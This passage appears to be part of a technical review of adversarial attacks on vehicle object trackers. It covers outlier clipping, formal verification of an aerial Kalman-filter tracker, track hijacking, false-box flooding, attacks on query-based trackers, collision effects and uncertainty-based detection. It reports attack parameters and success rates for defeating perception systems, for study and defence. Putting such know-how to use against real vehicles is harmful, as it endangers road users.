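Clipping still has little practical effect in ordinary driving. Gaussian residuals that exceed the threshold do so by 0.38 standard deviations on average, so with a standard deviation of 0.1 m and a gain of 0.5, clipping moves the estimate by about 2 cm. AB3DMOT's measured MOTA fell by less than 0.01, which is consistent with this calculation.

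That result depends heavily on the threshold. At the 99 percent quantile, AB3DMOT had a MOTA of 0.863 and a largest deviation under attack of 1.27 m. At 95 percent, MOTA was 0.854 and the largest deviation was 0.58 m. At 90 percent, the largest deviation fell to 0.42 m, but MOTA fell to 0.554.

Apollo's LiDAR tracker was sensitive in another way. Lowering the threshold to 85 percent brought its largest deviation back up to 4.37 m, almost the unpatched value, and skipping outlier removal raised it to 55.6 m, about twelve times that value. Pan and colleagues treat these results as support for their chosen design. They also suggest that anyone deploying it would have to retune the threshold.

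The patch also adds computing time. On five sequences, an unoptimised version slowed Apollo's LiDAR tracker by a factor of 10 to 17. On one of them, the tracker ran at 22.7 frames a second, below the 24 that Pan and colleagues count as real time. These timings exclude the detector.

It is hard to judge the effect of sudden manoeuvres from benchmark averages. Pan and colleagues accept that a car swerving or stopping abruptly would exceed the threshold. They expect little harm, because the detector still detects the car and the filter adapts over the next few frames.

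The worked example suggests that clipping can stop the filter from keeping up with a car that brakes hard. A clip of 0.2 m with a velocity gain of 0.1 lets the estimated velocity change by at most 0.2 m/s per frame, so the filter can't follow an acceleration above 2 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, then after one second the ordinary filter places it 0.4 m too far ahead and the clipped filter places it 2.4 m too far ahead. A real buffer would probably allow larger residuals along the road than across it, and other braking cars would raise the threshold. How much that helps depends on traffic, which the defender doesn't control.

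## Formal verification of a complete vehicle tracker

Clipping limits the influence of a single detection, but the proofs behind it described a simplified filter and left out the detector. Formal verification can be applied to a complete tracker, including its neural networks. A verifier takes a model of the system, a property the system should have and a budget for the attacker, then checks every attack the model allows within that budget. It either finds an attack that breaks the property, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists within the budget. Testing, by contrast, tries only some perturbations and can miss harmful ones.

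Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) describe *Practical Verification of Neural Network Enabled State Estimation System for Robotics* as the first study to verify a system in which a neural network supplies a filter's measurements. It covers only robustness. A longer version, *Formal verification of robustness and resilience of learning-enabled state estimation systems* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), adds resilience and two redesigns of the system. Both papers use an aerial-video tracker that Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested in *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*.

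### The aerial tracker

Wide-area motion imagery is video of a whole district taken from an aircraft. In the 2009 recordings that Sun and colleagues used, images from six cameras are stitched together to cover about 35 square kilometres. Each frame is 12,000 by 10,000 pixels, so one pixel is roughly half a metre across and a car is smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. The video has only 1.25 frames a second, so a car at 50 km/h moves about 20 pixels between frames, more than twice its own length.

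The detector works in four steps.

1. It aligns the previous four or five frames with the current one and combines them into a picture of the background.
2. It subtracts this background from the current frame, which leaves spots where something may have moved.
3. A convolutional network (the usual type of neural network for images) examines a window of 21 by 21 pixels around each spot, in the current frame and the three before it, and decides whether the window contains a moving vehicle.
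4. Where a spot is unusually large or close to another, a second network estimates where the separate vehicles are.

One Kalman filter follows one vehicle, starting from a point the operator supplies. Its state is a position and a velocity, and $R$ corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 pixels on each axis. In each frame, the filter takes the detection nearest to its prediction if the Mahalanobis distance is at most 2. It doesn't compare appearance. If no detection is inside this gate, the track coasts on its predictions. Tracking stops if the covariance grows past a set limit.

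With these settings and one frame as the unit of time, the covariance equations give a gate radius that settles at about 17 pixels, or 9 metres, on an established track. If the car then goes undetected, the gate widens.

| Consecutive frames without a match | Gate radius in the next frame | Area searched, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 pixels | 1 |
| 1 | 25 pixels | 2 |
| 2 | 34 pixels | 4 |
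| 3 | 45 pixels | 7 |
| 4 | 57 pixels | 11 |

A wider gate makes it easier to find the car again, but in traffic it also takes in more of the car's neighbours.

### What testing found

Sun and colleagues define reliability for a particular clip. Let $X$ be the sequence of images, $G(X)$ the track that the system produces from it and $X'$ an altered version. The system is reliable on $X$ if there is no $X'$ for which

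$$\|X' - X\|_p \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad D\big(G(X),\, G(X')\big) > E$$

The first condition keeps the alteration within the attacker's budget $\epsilon$, and the second requires the track to have moved by more than a tolerance $E$. The distance $D$ between two tracks can be the total, average or largest gap between their positions, or the number of frames in which the gap exceeds some limit. The definition compares the attacked track with the unattacked one, so a tracker that was already following the wrong car could still count as reliable.

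They then used DeepConcolic, a tool that generates test images for neural networks, to make the detector miss vehicles. Each test covered one to four consecutive frames, starting between frames 5 and 20 of a track of up to 30 frames. Some attacks permanently diverted the track from its original path. After others, the track returned to that path even though the detector had missed the vehicle as intended.

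The amount of damage was hard to predict. On one track, attacking frames 5 and 6 caused a larger deviation than attacking frames 11 and 12. The gate has almost settled by frame 5 under the published settings, so the traffic around the car is a likelier explanation than the filter having processed too few frames. On another track, attacking frames 9 and 10 did more harm than attacking frames 9, 10 and 11. A longer attack is therefore not always stronger, so a tester can't assume that a tracker which survives a long attack will survive a shorter one.

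### Robustness and resilience

Huang and colleagues split reliability into two properties. Let $g_t$ be the distance in frame $t$ between the original track and an attacked track $\rho'$, let $e$ be the last frame, and let $\varphi(\rho')$ be the total perturbation the attacker needs to produce $\rho'$. The robustness of the tracker on a clip is the answer to

$$\min_{\rho'}\ \varphi(\rho') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{t=0}^{e} g_t > E_{\text{total}}$$

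This is the smallest perturbation that makes the accumulated deviation exceed a limit. Resilience is the answer to

$$\min_{\rho'}\ \max_t\, g_t \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_e > E_{\text{end}}$$

This is the smallest peak deviation from which the track fails to return by the end of the clip. In both cases the verifier compares this minimum with a required value. If the smallest successful perturbation is 7 and the requirement is 5, the tracker is robust on that clip.

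Suppose robustness requires a total error of at most 120 pixels over 20 frames, and resilience requires a final error of at most 1 pixel. If an attack leaves the track 5 pixels to one side of the car for the whole clip, the total error is 100 pixels and the final error is 5, so the tracker is robust but not resilient. If an attack instead throws the track 60 pixels off for three frames and it then returns exactly to the car, the total is 180 and the final error is zero, so the tracker is resilient but not robust. Huang and colleagues found a case of each kind in the aerial video.

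The two properties are the same for a network that classifies a single image, because it has no later frames in which to recover. Software engineers also use "robustness" differently, to mean correct operation on invalid inputs. Huang and colleagues want machine learning researchers to align their definitions with the engineering ones.

### Searching every attacked track

The verifier can search all attacks only if the model has a finite number of possibilities, so Huang and colleagues restrict what the attacker can do. The attacker knows the filter's settings and can make the first network report "no vehicle" at a chosen spot, but can't invent vehicles or move them. If the tracked vehicle is hidden, the filter takes the next nearest detection inside the gate, which is another real vehicle, or coasts if there is none.

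The model is a labelled transition system, which is a set of states and the permitted moves between them. Here a state is the filter's estimate together with its covariance. From each state there is one transition for every detection the filter could accept in the next frame. Huang and colleagues add two things to the standard form:

- Each transition has a payoff, which is the size of the image change needed to hide the corresponding vehicle. Despite the name, it is a cost to the attacker.
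- The transitions out of a state have a partial order, which records which vehicles the attacker has to hide before the filter will accept a given one.

For example, three vehicles might lie 2, 9 and 15 pixels from the prediction and require 3, 4 and 5 units of perturbation to hide. Without an attack, the filter selects the first vehicle. An attacker needs 3 units to make it select the second, 7 to make it select the third, and 12 to leave it with none.

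The algorithm starts from the last state before the attack and lists every state the attacker could reach in the next frame, then every state reachable from those, and so on until the attack ends. It then continues each branch to the end of the clip with clean detections, because an error may grow or disappear after the attack stops. Finally, it discards the branches whose error stays within the limit and picks the remaining branch that needs the smallest perturbation.

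The number of branches grows exponentially with the length of the attack. With four options in each frame, a three-frame attack has 64 branches and a ten-frame attack has more than a million. Huang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. They prove this by converting the knapsack problem, which involves packing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, into a verification problem of this kind. Because of the exponential growth, they kept attacks to a few frames and ran the search offline.

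### What the counterexamples showed

In the main example, the attacker could interfere with frames 6, 7 and 8 of a 20-frame track. The search found 17 possible tracks, including the original. With limits of 120 for the total deviation and 1 for the final deviation, eight of the 16 attacked tracks exceeded the robustness limit and six never returned to the original track. The table lists six of the 16, with distances presumably in pixels.

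| Cost to the attacker | Total deviation | Largest deviation | Final deviation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | 24.75 | 14.53 | 0.01 | Within both limits |
| 6.81 | 530.24 | 53.65 | 53.65 | Breaks both |
| 11.65 | 5,467.95 | 936.98 | 936.98 | Breaks both |
| 12.63 | 7.23 | 4.42 | 0.01 | Within both limits |
| 19.44 | 103.17 | 26.62 | 0.07 | Within both limits |
| 20.01 | 138.59 | 30.51 | 0.06 | Breaks the total limit but recovers |

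The smallest attack that broke the robustness limit had a size of 6.81. The smallest peak deviation without recovery was 53.65, while a track that strayed by 30.51 still came back. Huang and colleagues chose the limits by hand, but these results depend little on them because the tracks in this scene either returned almost exactly to the car or lost it altogether. Any total-deviation limit between 25 and 530 would give the same minimum attack size, and any final-deviation limit between 0.07 and 53 would give the same peak.

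Larger perturbations did not reliably cause larger tracking errors. A perturbation of size 11.65 moved the track 937 pixels, while one of size 12.63 barely moved it. This agrees with the tests by Sun and colleagues and suggests that the error depends on whether another vehicle happens to be where the filter can follow it.

The filter limited the effect of errors in two ways. First, the gate capped the error from a single frame. In one scene, nearly doubling the amount of perturbation, from 10.47 to 20.58, made the filter accept a more distant vehicle, but one still inside the gate. Second, the filter kept most of its previous velocity estimate. In another scene, a one-frame attack made it accept a vehicle in the opposite lane. The filter still predicted motion in the original direction, so the oncoming vehicle was outside the gate in the next frame, and the track returned to its original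 path within four frames.

The settings given by Sun and colleagues show how narrow this margin can be. On an established track, the position gain is about 0.67 and the velocity gain about 0.35 per frame, so a false match moves the next prediction by roughly the distance between the false detection and the old prediction. If the old prediction was accurate and the false match was at the edge of the gate, the real car will be at the edge of the gate in the next frame. A second false match in the same direction can put the prediction about 40 pixels from the car, far outside the normal gate of 17 pixels.

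The same filter can also prolong an error. If it accepts a neighbouring vehicle with similar motion, later detections of that vehicle confirm the false track and keep the covariance small. The filter has no record of the original car that could expose the mistake. When the attacker hides every vehicle in the gate, the search area widens, and the tracker may then recover the original car or pick up a different one.

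### A monitor and joint filters

The counterexamples led Huang and colleagues to two changes. The first is a runtime monitor that watches the filter's covariance. If $P^{\text{pos}}_t$ is the part of the covariance that concerns position, the monitor raises an alarm whenever

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(P^{\text{pos}}_t\big) > \operatorname{tr}\big(P^{\text{pos}}_{t-1}\big)$$

The trace, written tr, is the sum of the variances along the two axes. In normal operation it falls and then levels off, and it rises when the filter has to skip an update. The monitor therefore responds to the disappearance of a car, which residual tests can't do. (Other monitors check the detections themselves for consistency over time.)

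The covariance doesn't depend on where an accepted detection was, so the monitor raises no alarm when a track jumps straight to a neighbouring car.

The second change, joint Kalman filters, handles that case by tracking the neighbours too. In each frame, the system calculates how likely each detection is under each track's prediction, then matches detections to tracks from the most likely pair to the least, using each detection once. If the attacker hides the main car, the system normally matches the neighbour's detection to the neighbour's own track and continues the main track from its predictions alone. The system starts a new track when unmatched detections near the main car appear close enough together in two successive frames, and it drops neighbours that move far away.

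The two changes complement each other because the joint filters turn a false match into a missing one, which the monitor detects. When Huang and colleagues repeated the search on the scene with 17 tracks, only the original track remained, so they report the cost of a successful attack as infinite. The resilience figures stayed at 53.65 and 30.51. Huang and colleagues explain that neither change helps a track return once it has moved to the wrong vehicle, and they suggest adding information about the vehicles' appearance and the road network.

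The search removed every attacked track that would have raised an alarm, so "infinite" means only that no modelled attack in this scene could move the track undetected. It doesn't mean that the tracker can still locate the car after an alarm, or that an operator would know what to do next.

The monitor may also raise many alarms when there is no attack. If the filter's noise settings were exact, about one genuine detection in seven would fall outside a two-dimensional gate of two standard deviations, and about 95 percent of clean 20-frame tracks would set off at least one alarm. The real rate is probably lower, since the noise settings look large for such small vehicles, and Huang and colleagues show a clean track whose uncertainty falls smoothly. But every car that the detector missed without an attack would also cause an alarm, unless another detection took its place.

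Huang and colleagues say that the redesign improved robustness without harming tracking precision, but they found the joint filters less effective on bends, because a constant-velocity prediction continues in a straight line. A car that enters a bend with a 30-metre radius at 36 km/h and stays hidden for three frames reappears about 17 metres from its predicted position. In dense traffic, another vehicle may well be closer to that position. The joint filters are also briefly vulnerable when a new vehicle arrives, because it does not yet have a track to which its first two detections can be assigned.

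### How far the guarantee reaches

The proof of robustness applies to one recorded scene and an attack on three particular frames. A different street, or the same street a minute later, has different vehicles inside the gate and needs its own search. Running the search on many scenes would give a failure rate, which is useful evidence but would not prove that the tracker is robust in a new scene.

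Huang and colleagues also left displaced boxes out of the model because they considered the tracker well protected against position errors. That may be reasonable for spots found by background subtraction, but it means the model doesn't cover track hijacking. A tracker for a vehicle's forward camera would need a model in which boxes can move continuously, so listing every possible detection would no longer work.

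The weakest part of the claim is its estimate of how much perturbation the attacker needs. The estimate comes from existing attack algorithms, chiefly DeepFool, which uses repeated approximation to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. DeepFool usually finds a small perturbation but doesn't prove that no smaller one exists. So although the verifier searches exhaustively over which vehicles to hide, it only approximates how much perturbation is needed to hide them. An attacker with a better algorithm might achieve the 6.81 result with less perturbation. Closing this gap would require a proven lower bound on the perturbation needed for each image, which means verifying the network as well.

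Adding up the perturbation needed to hide each vehicle separately is another simplification. The network's input includes three earlier frames along with the current one, and the background comes from four or five, so changing frame 6 of the actual video would also affect decisions in frames 7, 8 and 9. The windows around two cars also overlap if the cars are less than 21 pixels apart. Hiding both cars together might take less perturbation than hiding each separately, or hiding one might make the other easier to detect.

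## Attack experiments measured at the track

Huang and colleagues' search covered three frames of one aerial scene. Other researchers have attacked the detectors of undefended trackers and measured the effect on the track. Their results vary widely. In some tests most of the detector's errors did not affect the track, while in others one to three bad frames were enough to make the tracker lose an object.

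### Hijacking a single car

In 2019, Jia and colleagues randomly sampled 100 clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a dashcam video dataset, and chose 20 that suited their two attack scenarios. In ten clips, the attack pushed the track of a parked car towards the middle of the road, as if the car were cutting in. In the other ten, it pushed the track of a car driving ahead off the road. They used YOLOv3, a fast detection network from 2018, with a tracker that matched boxes by overlap and used a standard Kalman filter. The tracker's main settings were a confirmation count of 6 and a deletion age of 60, and the second settings were a count of 2 and an age of 5.

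Hijacking succeeded almost every time with three attacked frames. Jia and colleagues also reproduced an earlier patch attack that only hid the car. Unless this attack kept the car hidden for the full deletion age, it succeeded at most about 25 percent of the time, and only when the camera vehicle happened to change heading while the car was hidden, so that the car reappeared away from its predicted position. Otherwise the track continued along its predicted path and picked up the car again.

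The attacker has to displace the box only in the first attacked frame. After that, the attacker can hide the car, because the filter has already stored the false velocity. A monitor that checks residuals may therefore have only one unusual residual to detect.

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack which only hides objects would need to fool the detector in more than 98 percent of frames, because 59 successes out of 60 are not enough. But the rate needed depends on how long the object stays in view. Assuming frames are independent, an attack that works 98.3 percent of the time has only a 36 percent chance of hiding a car for 60 particular frames in a row. A car that stays in view for 30 seconds, however, is visible for 900 frames, and a 95 percent success rate then gives about a 90 percent chance of at least one 60-frame run. At 72 percent, the best road-test figure they cite, such a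 run is still practically impossible. Real failures tend to cluster because consecutive frames look alike, so long runs are probably more common than these calculations suggest.

The measurement noise covariance $R$ had little effect on how many frames the attack needed. The average stayed between two and three frames across the usual range of $R$, 0.01 to 10, so tuning $R$ within this range is a weak defence.

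With only one attacked frame, hijacking succeeded in 50 percent of cases at an $R$ of 0.1 and in 30 percent at 0.01. I would have expected the opposite, because a lower $R$ makes the filter follow a false box more closely.

The gain barely changes when $R$ is this small, though. If $P$ is 4 square pixels, lowering $R$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the gain only from 0.976 to 0.998. The gap between 50 and 30 percent is also only four of the 20 clips.

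Parked cars were easier to hijack than moving ones. A parked car moves outwards in the image as the camera vehicle drives past, so pushing its track towards the centre opposes that motion and makes the real car harder to match afterwards.

The near-perfect success rate comes from a small sample. Even if all 20 attacks had succeeded, the true rate for clips like these could be as low as 86 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Jia and colleagues computed a new digital patch for each attacked frame, whereas a printed patch has to work unchanged in all of them. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) reports that follow-up work by Jia's group questioned how practical the attack was, because one patch has to remove the true box and create a false one at the same time.

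Hijacking's advantage over hiding also depends on the deletion age. At a deletion age of 5, an attacker can make the tracker drop the car's track by hiding the car for five frames, only two more than hijacking needs. The phantom track left by hijacking lasts a sixth of a second instead of two seconds, so it does less harm.

### A flood of false boxes

Wu and colleagues tested a sustained attack on every object at once. They generated 300 frames of video on each of seven maps in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and perturbed every frame. They designed the attack to produce as many small, high-confidence boxes as possible. They paired two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, with four trackers: SORT, OC-SORT (a version of SORT that handles motion better), and Deep SORT and Strong SORT, which also compare appearance.

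Under attack, the four trackers' HOTA scores with YOLOv3 fell from 53.45–56.19 percent to 14.85–17.03 percent. With YOLOv4, they fell to 25.06–26.86 percent. For a given detector, the trackers' scores under attack differed by about two points at most, so neither appearance matching nor the better motion model gave much protection. Scores under attack were about ten points higher with YOLOv4, which produced fewer but larger false boxes.

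The worst MOTA was −772.60 percent, which mainly reflects the number of false boxes. A tracker that followed every car perfectly but reported 8.7 false boxes for each one would get the same MOTA. Its HOTA at that overlap threshold would be at most 32 percent, even if it made no identity errors. HOTA therefore also mixes damage to real tracks with the effect of false boxes. The two would affect a planner very differently, since it might brake for a false box but drive into a car the tracker had lost.

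The tracks hardly changed at the start of each clip. Wu and colleagues improved the perturbation by one step per frame, so the first frames contained few false boxes. A confirmation count can remove scattered false boxes like these, but not boxes that persist in roughly the same place, and a slowly changing perturbation presumably produces many of those. More computation per frame would have made the attack stronger from the start, so the reported averages may understate its potential strength.

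The universal perturbation was generally weaker but still lowered MOTA, HOTA and IDF1 for both detectors. Wu and colleagues learned it on the map that generalised best to the others, which slightly favours the attacker. Most of its false boxes were birds (with YOLOv3) or chairs (with YOLOv4), which a vehicle tracker would discard, so the scores could greatly overstate the effect on a real driving system. But an attacker could get around this filtering by targeting a particular class, which Wu and colleagues suggest as future work.

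YOLOv3 dates from 2018 and YOLOv4 from 2020, so the results are weak evidence of how current detectors would behave. The ten-point gap between the two suggests that the choice of detector matters a good deal.

### Trackers that carry learned queries

In some newer trackers, the network keeps a list of numbers for each object, called a query, which represents the object's appearance and motion. The network passes the query from frame to frame and updates it with each new image. These trackers have no Kalman filter and no separate matching step.

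Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, attacked five trackers of this type on two sets of pedestrian videos, MOT17 and MOT20, which have about 21 and 150 people per frame. They had full access to each network and could change a pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. Their main tests perturbed only one frame.

The table gives HOTA on MOT17 under two new attacks, query flooding and memory corruption, and two older ones. Query flooding creates false tracks that look persistent, which can crowd out real ones because the tracker has a fixed number of queries. Memory corruption makes each person's query differ sharply from its previous value, which breaks the link to that person's history. In the table, "plain flooding" means producing many false boxes without trying to make them persist.

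| Tracker | No attack | Hijacking | Plain flooding | Query flooding | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 46.1 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 56.3 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 46.8 |
| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 55.9 | 42.4 | 41.4 | 41.6 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 57.4 | 54.4 | 45.5 | 48.0 |
| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 51.7 | 40.0 | 37.3 | 41.7 |

The stronger of the two new attacks lowered each tracker's score by 13 to 26 points. On the more crowded MOT20, the drop was 15 to 32 points.

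Plain flooding beat the better of Bouzidi and colleagues' new attacks, or came within about one point of it, in five of the ten combinations of tracker and dataset, although they say that their attacks outperform the older ones. The new attacks had a clear advantage mainly against trackers with a longer memory. On MOT20, plain flooding lowered MeMOTR's score by only 7 points, while memory corruption lowered it by 32.

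Hijacking was usually weaker here, which makes sense because the attack was designed around a Kalman filter. Even so, it lowered the scores of MOTR and MeMOTR by more than 11 points on each dataset.

An attack can damage the track much more than the detections. When an attack corrupted MOTR's memory on MOT17, detection accuracy rose slightly, from 49.9 to 51.4, while association accuracy fell from 70.4 to 42.2. The tracker still detected people but often confused their identities. *See No Evil* (2025) reports that association also fell more than detection in trackers that follow objects specified by a written description.

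In one example, a single attacked frame made MeMOTR drop every track and start no new ones for 15 frames. That gap seems too short to explain the average results. Query flooding lowered MeMOTR's detection accuracy on MOT17 by 40 percent. A 15-frame gap would do that only in a clip of about 40 frames, but MOT17's videos are hundreds of frames long. Either the damage usually lasts much longer than in the example, or the scores cover short stretches around the attack.

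Bouzidi and colleagues argue that conventional trackers limit the spread of such errors because they match boxes again in each frame. This is only partly true, since a Kalman filter also carries a false velocity into later frames.

Attacks were less effective when the attacker had no access to the target network. In tests with three attacked frames, query flooding computed on MeMOTR reduced its HOTA from 67.4 to 29.1, while perturbations computed on the other four trackers reduced it to between 55 and 61. Attacks transferred better between trackers with similar designs, such as MOTR and MOTRv2.

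The researchers also simulated two ways of interfering with a camera from a distance. Sound can shake the camera's stabiliser and blur the image, and electromagnetic pulses can add coloured stripes. With three attacked frames, the memory-corruption versions lowered HOTA by between 5 and 19 points. *See No Evil* also found simulated acoustic interference weaker than direct changes to pixels. The interference lowered one tracker's HOTA by 11.8 percent, to 56.87.

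### Partial recovery from simple filtering

Bouzidi and colleagues then tried three simple treatments of the attacked image: random colour changes, slight blurring and random noise. All three gave similar results. The table shows the HOTA on MOT17 with added noise, and how much of the loss the noise recovered.

| Tracker | Query flooding, with noise | Loss recovered | Memory corruption, with noise | Loss recovered |
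|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 47.0 | 9% | 46.4 | 4% |
| MOTRv2 | 53.2 | 67% | 52.6 | 44% |
| MeMOTR | 63.4 | 85% | 57.0 | 60% |
| Samba | 56.2 | 61% | 51.0 | 20% |
| CO-MOT | 53.4 | 77% | 53.5 | 72% |

They reason that noise disrupts the fine pixel patterns that false queries rely on, while memory corruption alters features that the tracker needs. This explanation fits MeMOTR and Samba, but it fits CO-MOT less well, because noise recovered nearly as much from one attack as from the other.

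These results probably overstate the protection because the attack was not adaptive, meaning the attacker computed the perturbation without allowing for the treatments. The comparison also lacks a score for treated but unattacked video, so some of the remaining gap could come from the treatment itself. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than three times the largest change the attacker could make to a pixel, and noise that strong may well harm ordinary tracking.

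### Effects on driving

A wrong track matters on the road only if it changes what the vehicle or driver does. Ma and colleagues (2020) estimated this effect for a forward collision warning, using measurements recorded in CARLA and a simple model of the driver. They changed the camera's measurements directly and did not alter the radar's.

In the first scenario, a car travelling at 27 m/s approaches one travelling at 17 m/s. The driver takes 1.2 seconds to react to a red warning. Without an attack, braking starts at a distance of 14.57 m and requires 12.76 m, so the cars don't collide. The attack suppresses the first ten red warnings, which delays braking by half a second. Braking then starts at 9.58 m, and the cars collide.

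The model predicts an impact at about 5 m/s because it assumes gentle braking, at 0.4 g. Braking at 0.54 g would avoid the collision, and a dry road allows considerably harder braking than that. But even without the attack, the driver has only 0.18 seconds to spare, so the 0.2 seconds for which hijacking removes a real car from the tracker's output could matter.

The second scenario uses false red warnings to make the driver brake for two seconds, so that a following car hits the vehicle from behind. This happens only if the following car is 7 m behind at 27 m/s, a gap of about a quarter of a second, and its driver does not brake at all.

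The attack also needed large changes. When each measurement could change by at most 14 (in metres or metres per second), the attack suppressed none of the ten warnings. It suppressed four with a limit of 16 and all ten with a limit of 18. Most of the change was to velocity. At the upper limit, the camera could report the car ahead pulling away at 8 m/s while the radar reported it approaching at 10 m/s. The filter blended these measurements without checking whether they agreed.

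In *Learning Image Attacks toward Vision Guided Autonomous Vehicles*, Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2021) tested attacks in a closed loop, where the attacked images steered a simulated car and the car's movements determined the next images. The car followed another car using detections smoothed by a Kalman filter. Malware between the camera and the detector altered pixels by up to 10 or 20 levels out of 255. It learned by trial and error over 40 episodes and didn't need to know the car's position or speed.

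Each run ended with a score of 100 for a collision or 0 if the time ran out, and the attacker also earned smaller rewards for increasing the distance between the cars. The average was 1.48 in ten normal runs and 70.9 in ten attacked runs, with a standard deviation of 44.4 in the attacked runs. These figures are consistent with seven collisions in the ten attacked runs. The experiment shows that filtering doesn't prevent a sustained attack from causing crashes, but Yoon and colleagues didn't run the same car without the filter, so we can't tell whether filtering helped.

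Speed is a practical obstacle for these attacks. One trained network produced a perturbation in 7 milliseconds, but a conventional method took 308 milliseconds for ten steps, which is too slow for a system that processes ten images a second. The attack by Bouzidi and colleagues took about three seconds per frame on a more powerful graphics card, although an attacker could compute some perturbations in advance.

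*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) evaluated three object-hiding attacks on four detectors, with tracking, planning and control included. It identified limitations that kept these attacks from strongly affecting driving, and proposed a new attack designed around the whole system.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments test different kinds of detector error, and a tracker's rules handle each kind differently. An example is a tracker that runs at 30 frames a second, has a confirmation count of 6 and a deletion age of 60, and keeps reporting a track while the track coasts.

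| Error in the detections | Frames attacked | Frames with a false track |
|---|---|---|
| A car disappears but keeps its course | 10 | 0 |
| A car's box shifts, then the car disappears, and the track is lost | 3 | About 60 |
| False boxes appear in fixed places | 300 | About 355 |

The brief disappearance has no effect on the tracker's output. The targeted shift causes an error that lasts about 20 times as long as the attack. In the flood attack, the tracker starts reporting the false objects after a delay of five frames and continues until two seconds after the attack ends. A researcher could therefore conclude that tracking protects well, makes things worse or has little effect, depending on which attack they tested.

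The use of different metrics adds to the disagreement. Jia and colleagues counted whether one chosen car lost its track, while HOTA averages over every object in the video, so hijacking the track of one pedestrian out of 150 would barely lower it. A flood of false boxes lowers HOTA sharply, even if most of them are false detections of birds in the sky.

Raising the confirmation count doesn't solve the problem. Doubling it to 12 would delay the flood by another 0.2 seconds, but it would also increase the time the real car is missing after a hijack from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

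## Experiments on spotting attacks from the detector's uncertainty

The trackers in those experiments had no mechanism for detecting attacks on their detectors. The detector's own uncertainty might provide a warning. The hypothesis is that attacked images fall in regions poorly covered by the network's training data, so a network that estimates its uncertainty should output a higher value for them.

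Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, give the usual reason why a detector's uncertainty can reveal an attack. A network learns from its training data what ordinary images look like, and an attack pushes an image towards regions that the data hardly covered. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, add that attacked images tend to lie near a decision boundary, where a small change to the input changes the network's answer.

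These two reasons imply different symptoms. Networks with different weights should give different outputs for an image far from the training data, while even a single network should have low confidence for an image near a decision boundary. An attacker can avoid the second symptom by pushing the image well past the boundary, so that the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Estimating the uncertainty

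An ordinary network returns the same output every time it processes the same image. Three of the four common methods for estimating uncertainty therefore vary the network and measure how much its output changes.

- Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero. Engineers normally use it only in training, but leaving it on makes each pass slightly different.
- An ensemble is a group of networks with different weights that all process the same image.
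- A Bayesian network stores a probability distribution for each weight, usually a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. Each pass draws a new set of weights.
- An evidential network needs only one pass. It outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and a small total means that it is unsure.

Finding the exact distribution of the weights isn't feasible, because it would mean summing over every possible setting of all of them. Variational inference instead adjusts the means and spreads until the distribution they define is as close as possible to the exact one. Chua, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Uncertainty in Exceedance of Threshold (DUET)*, warn that this method often gives confidence intervals that are too narrow.

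Two standard measures summarise the output of several passes. Predictive entropy measures how undecided the averaged answer is. Mutual information measures how much of that indecision comes from disagreement between passes. If pass $t$ of $T$ gives the class probabilities $p_t$, and $\bar p$ is their average, then

$$\mathrm{Ent}(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

$$\text{mutual information} = \mathrm{Ent}(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{Ent}(p_t)$$

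where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. The table gives both measures, in bits, for a network that makes two passes and chooses between "car" and "not a car".

| Probability of "car" in the two passes | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of one pass | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
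| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same predictive entropy, but the passes disagree only in the third. Mutual information therefore estimates epistemic uncertainty, while the average entropy of a single pass is closer to aleatoric uncertainty. The last row has the lowest uncertainty in the table, yet it could be a real car under an attack that makes both passes give a wrong prediction.

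An evidential network outputs evidence $e_i \ge 0$ for each of $N$ classes. Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, use the standard formulas:

$$a_i = e_i + 1, \qquad A = \sum_i a_i, \qquad \text{probability of class } i = \frac{a_i}{A}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{N}{A}$$

With six classes and no evidence, every class has a probability of one sixth and the uncertainty is 1. If the network outputs 24 units of evidence for one class, that class has a probability of 25/30, or 0.83, and the uncertainty falls to 0.2. If it outputs 12 units for each of two classes, those two are equally likely, but the uncertainty is still 0.2 because the formula uses only the total amount of evidence and ignores conflict between classes.

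### Why detectors are harder to score

A classifier returns one list of probabilities for each image, so the lists from ten passes can be compared directly. A detector may return a different number of boxes on each pass. One pass may detect a car, the next may place it four pixels to the left, and a third may miss it. The monitor therefore has to match the boxes that belong to the same object before it can calculate entropy.

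How the monitor treats passes that miss an object can reverse the result. Suppose three passes out of ten report a car with a probability of 0.9. If the monitor averages only those three, the detection looks confident and unanimous. If it counts the seven misses as probabilities of zero, the average is 0.27 and the mutual information is 0.70 bits, which indicates strong disagreement between passes.

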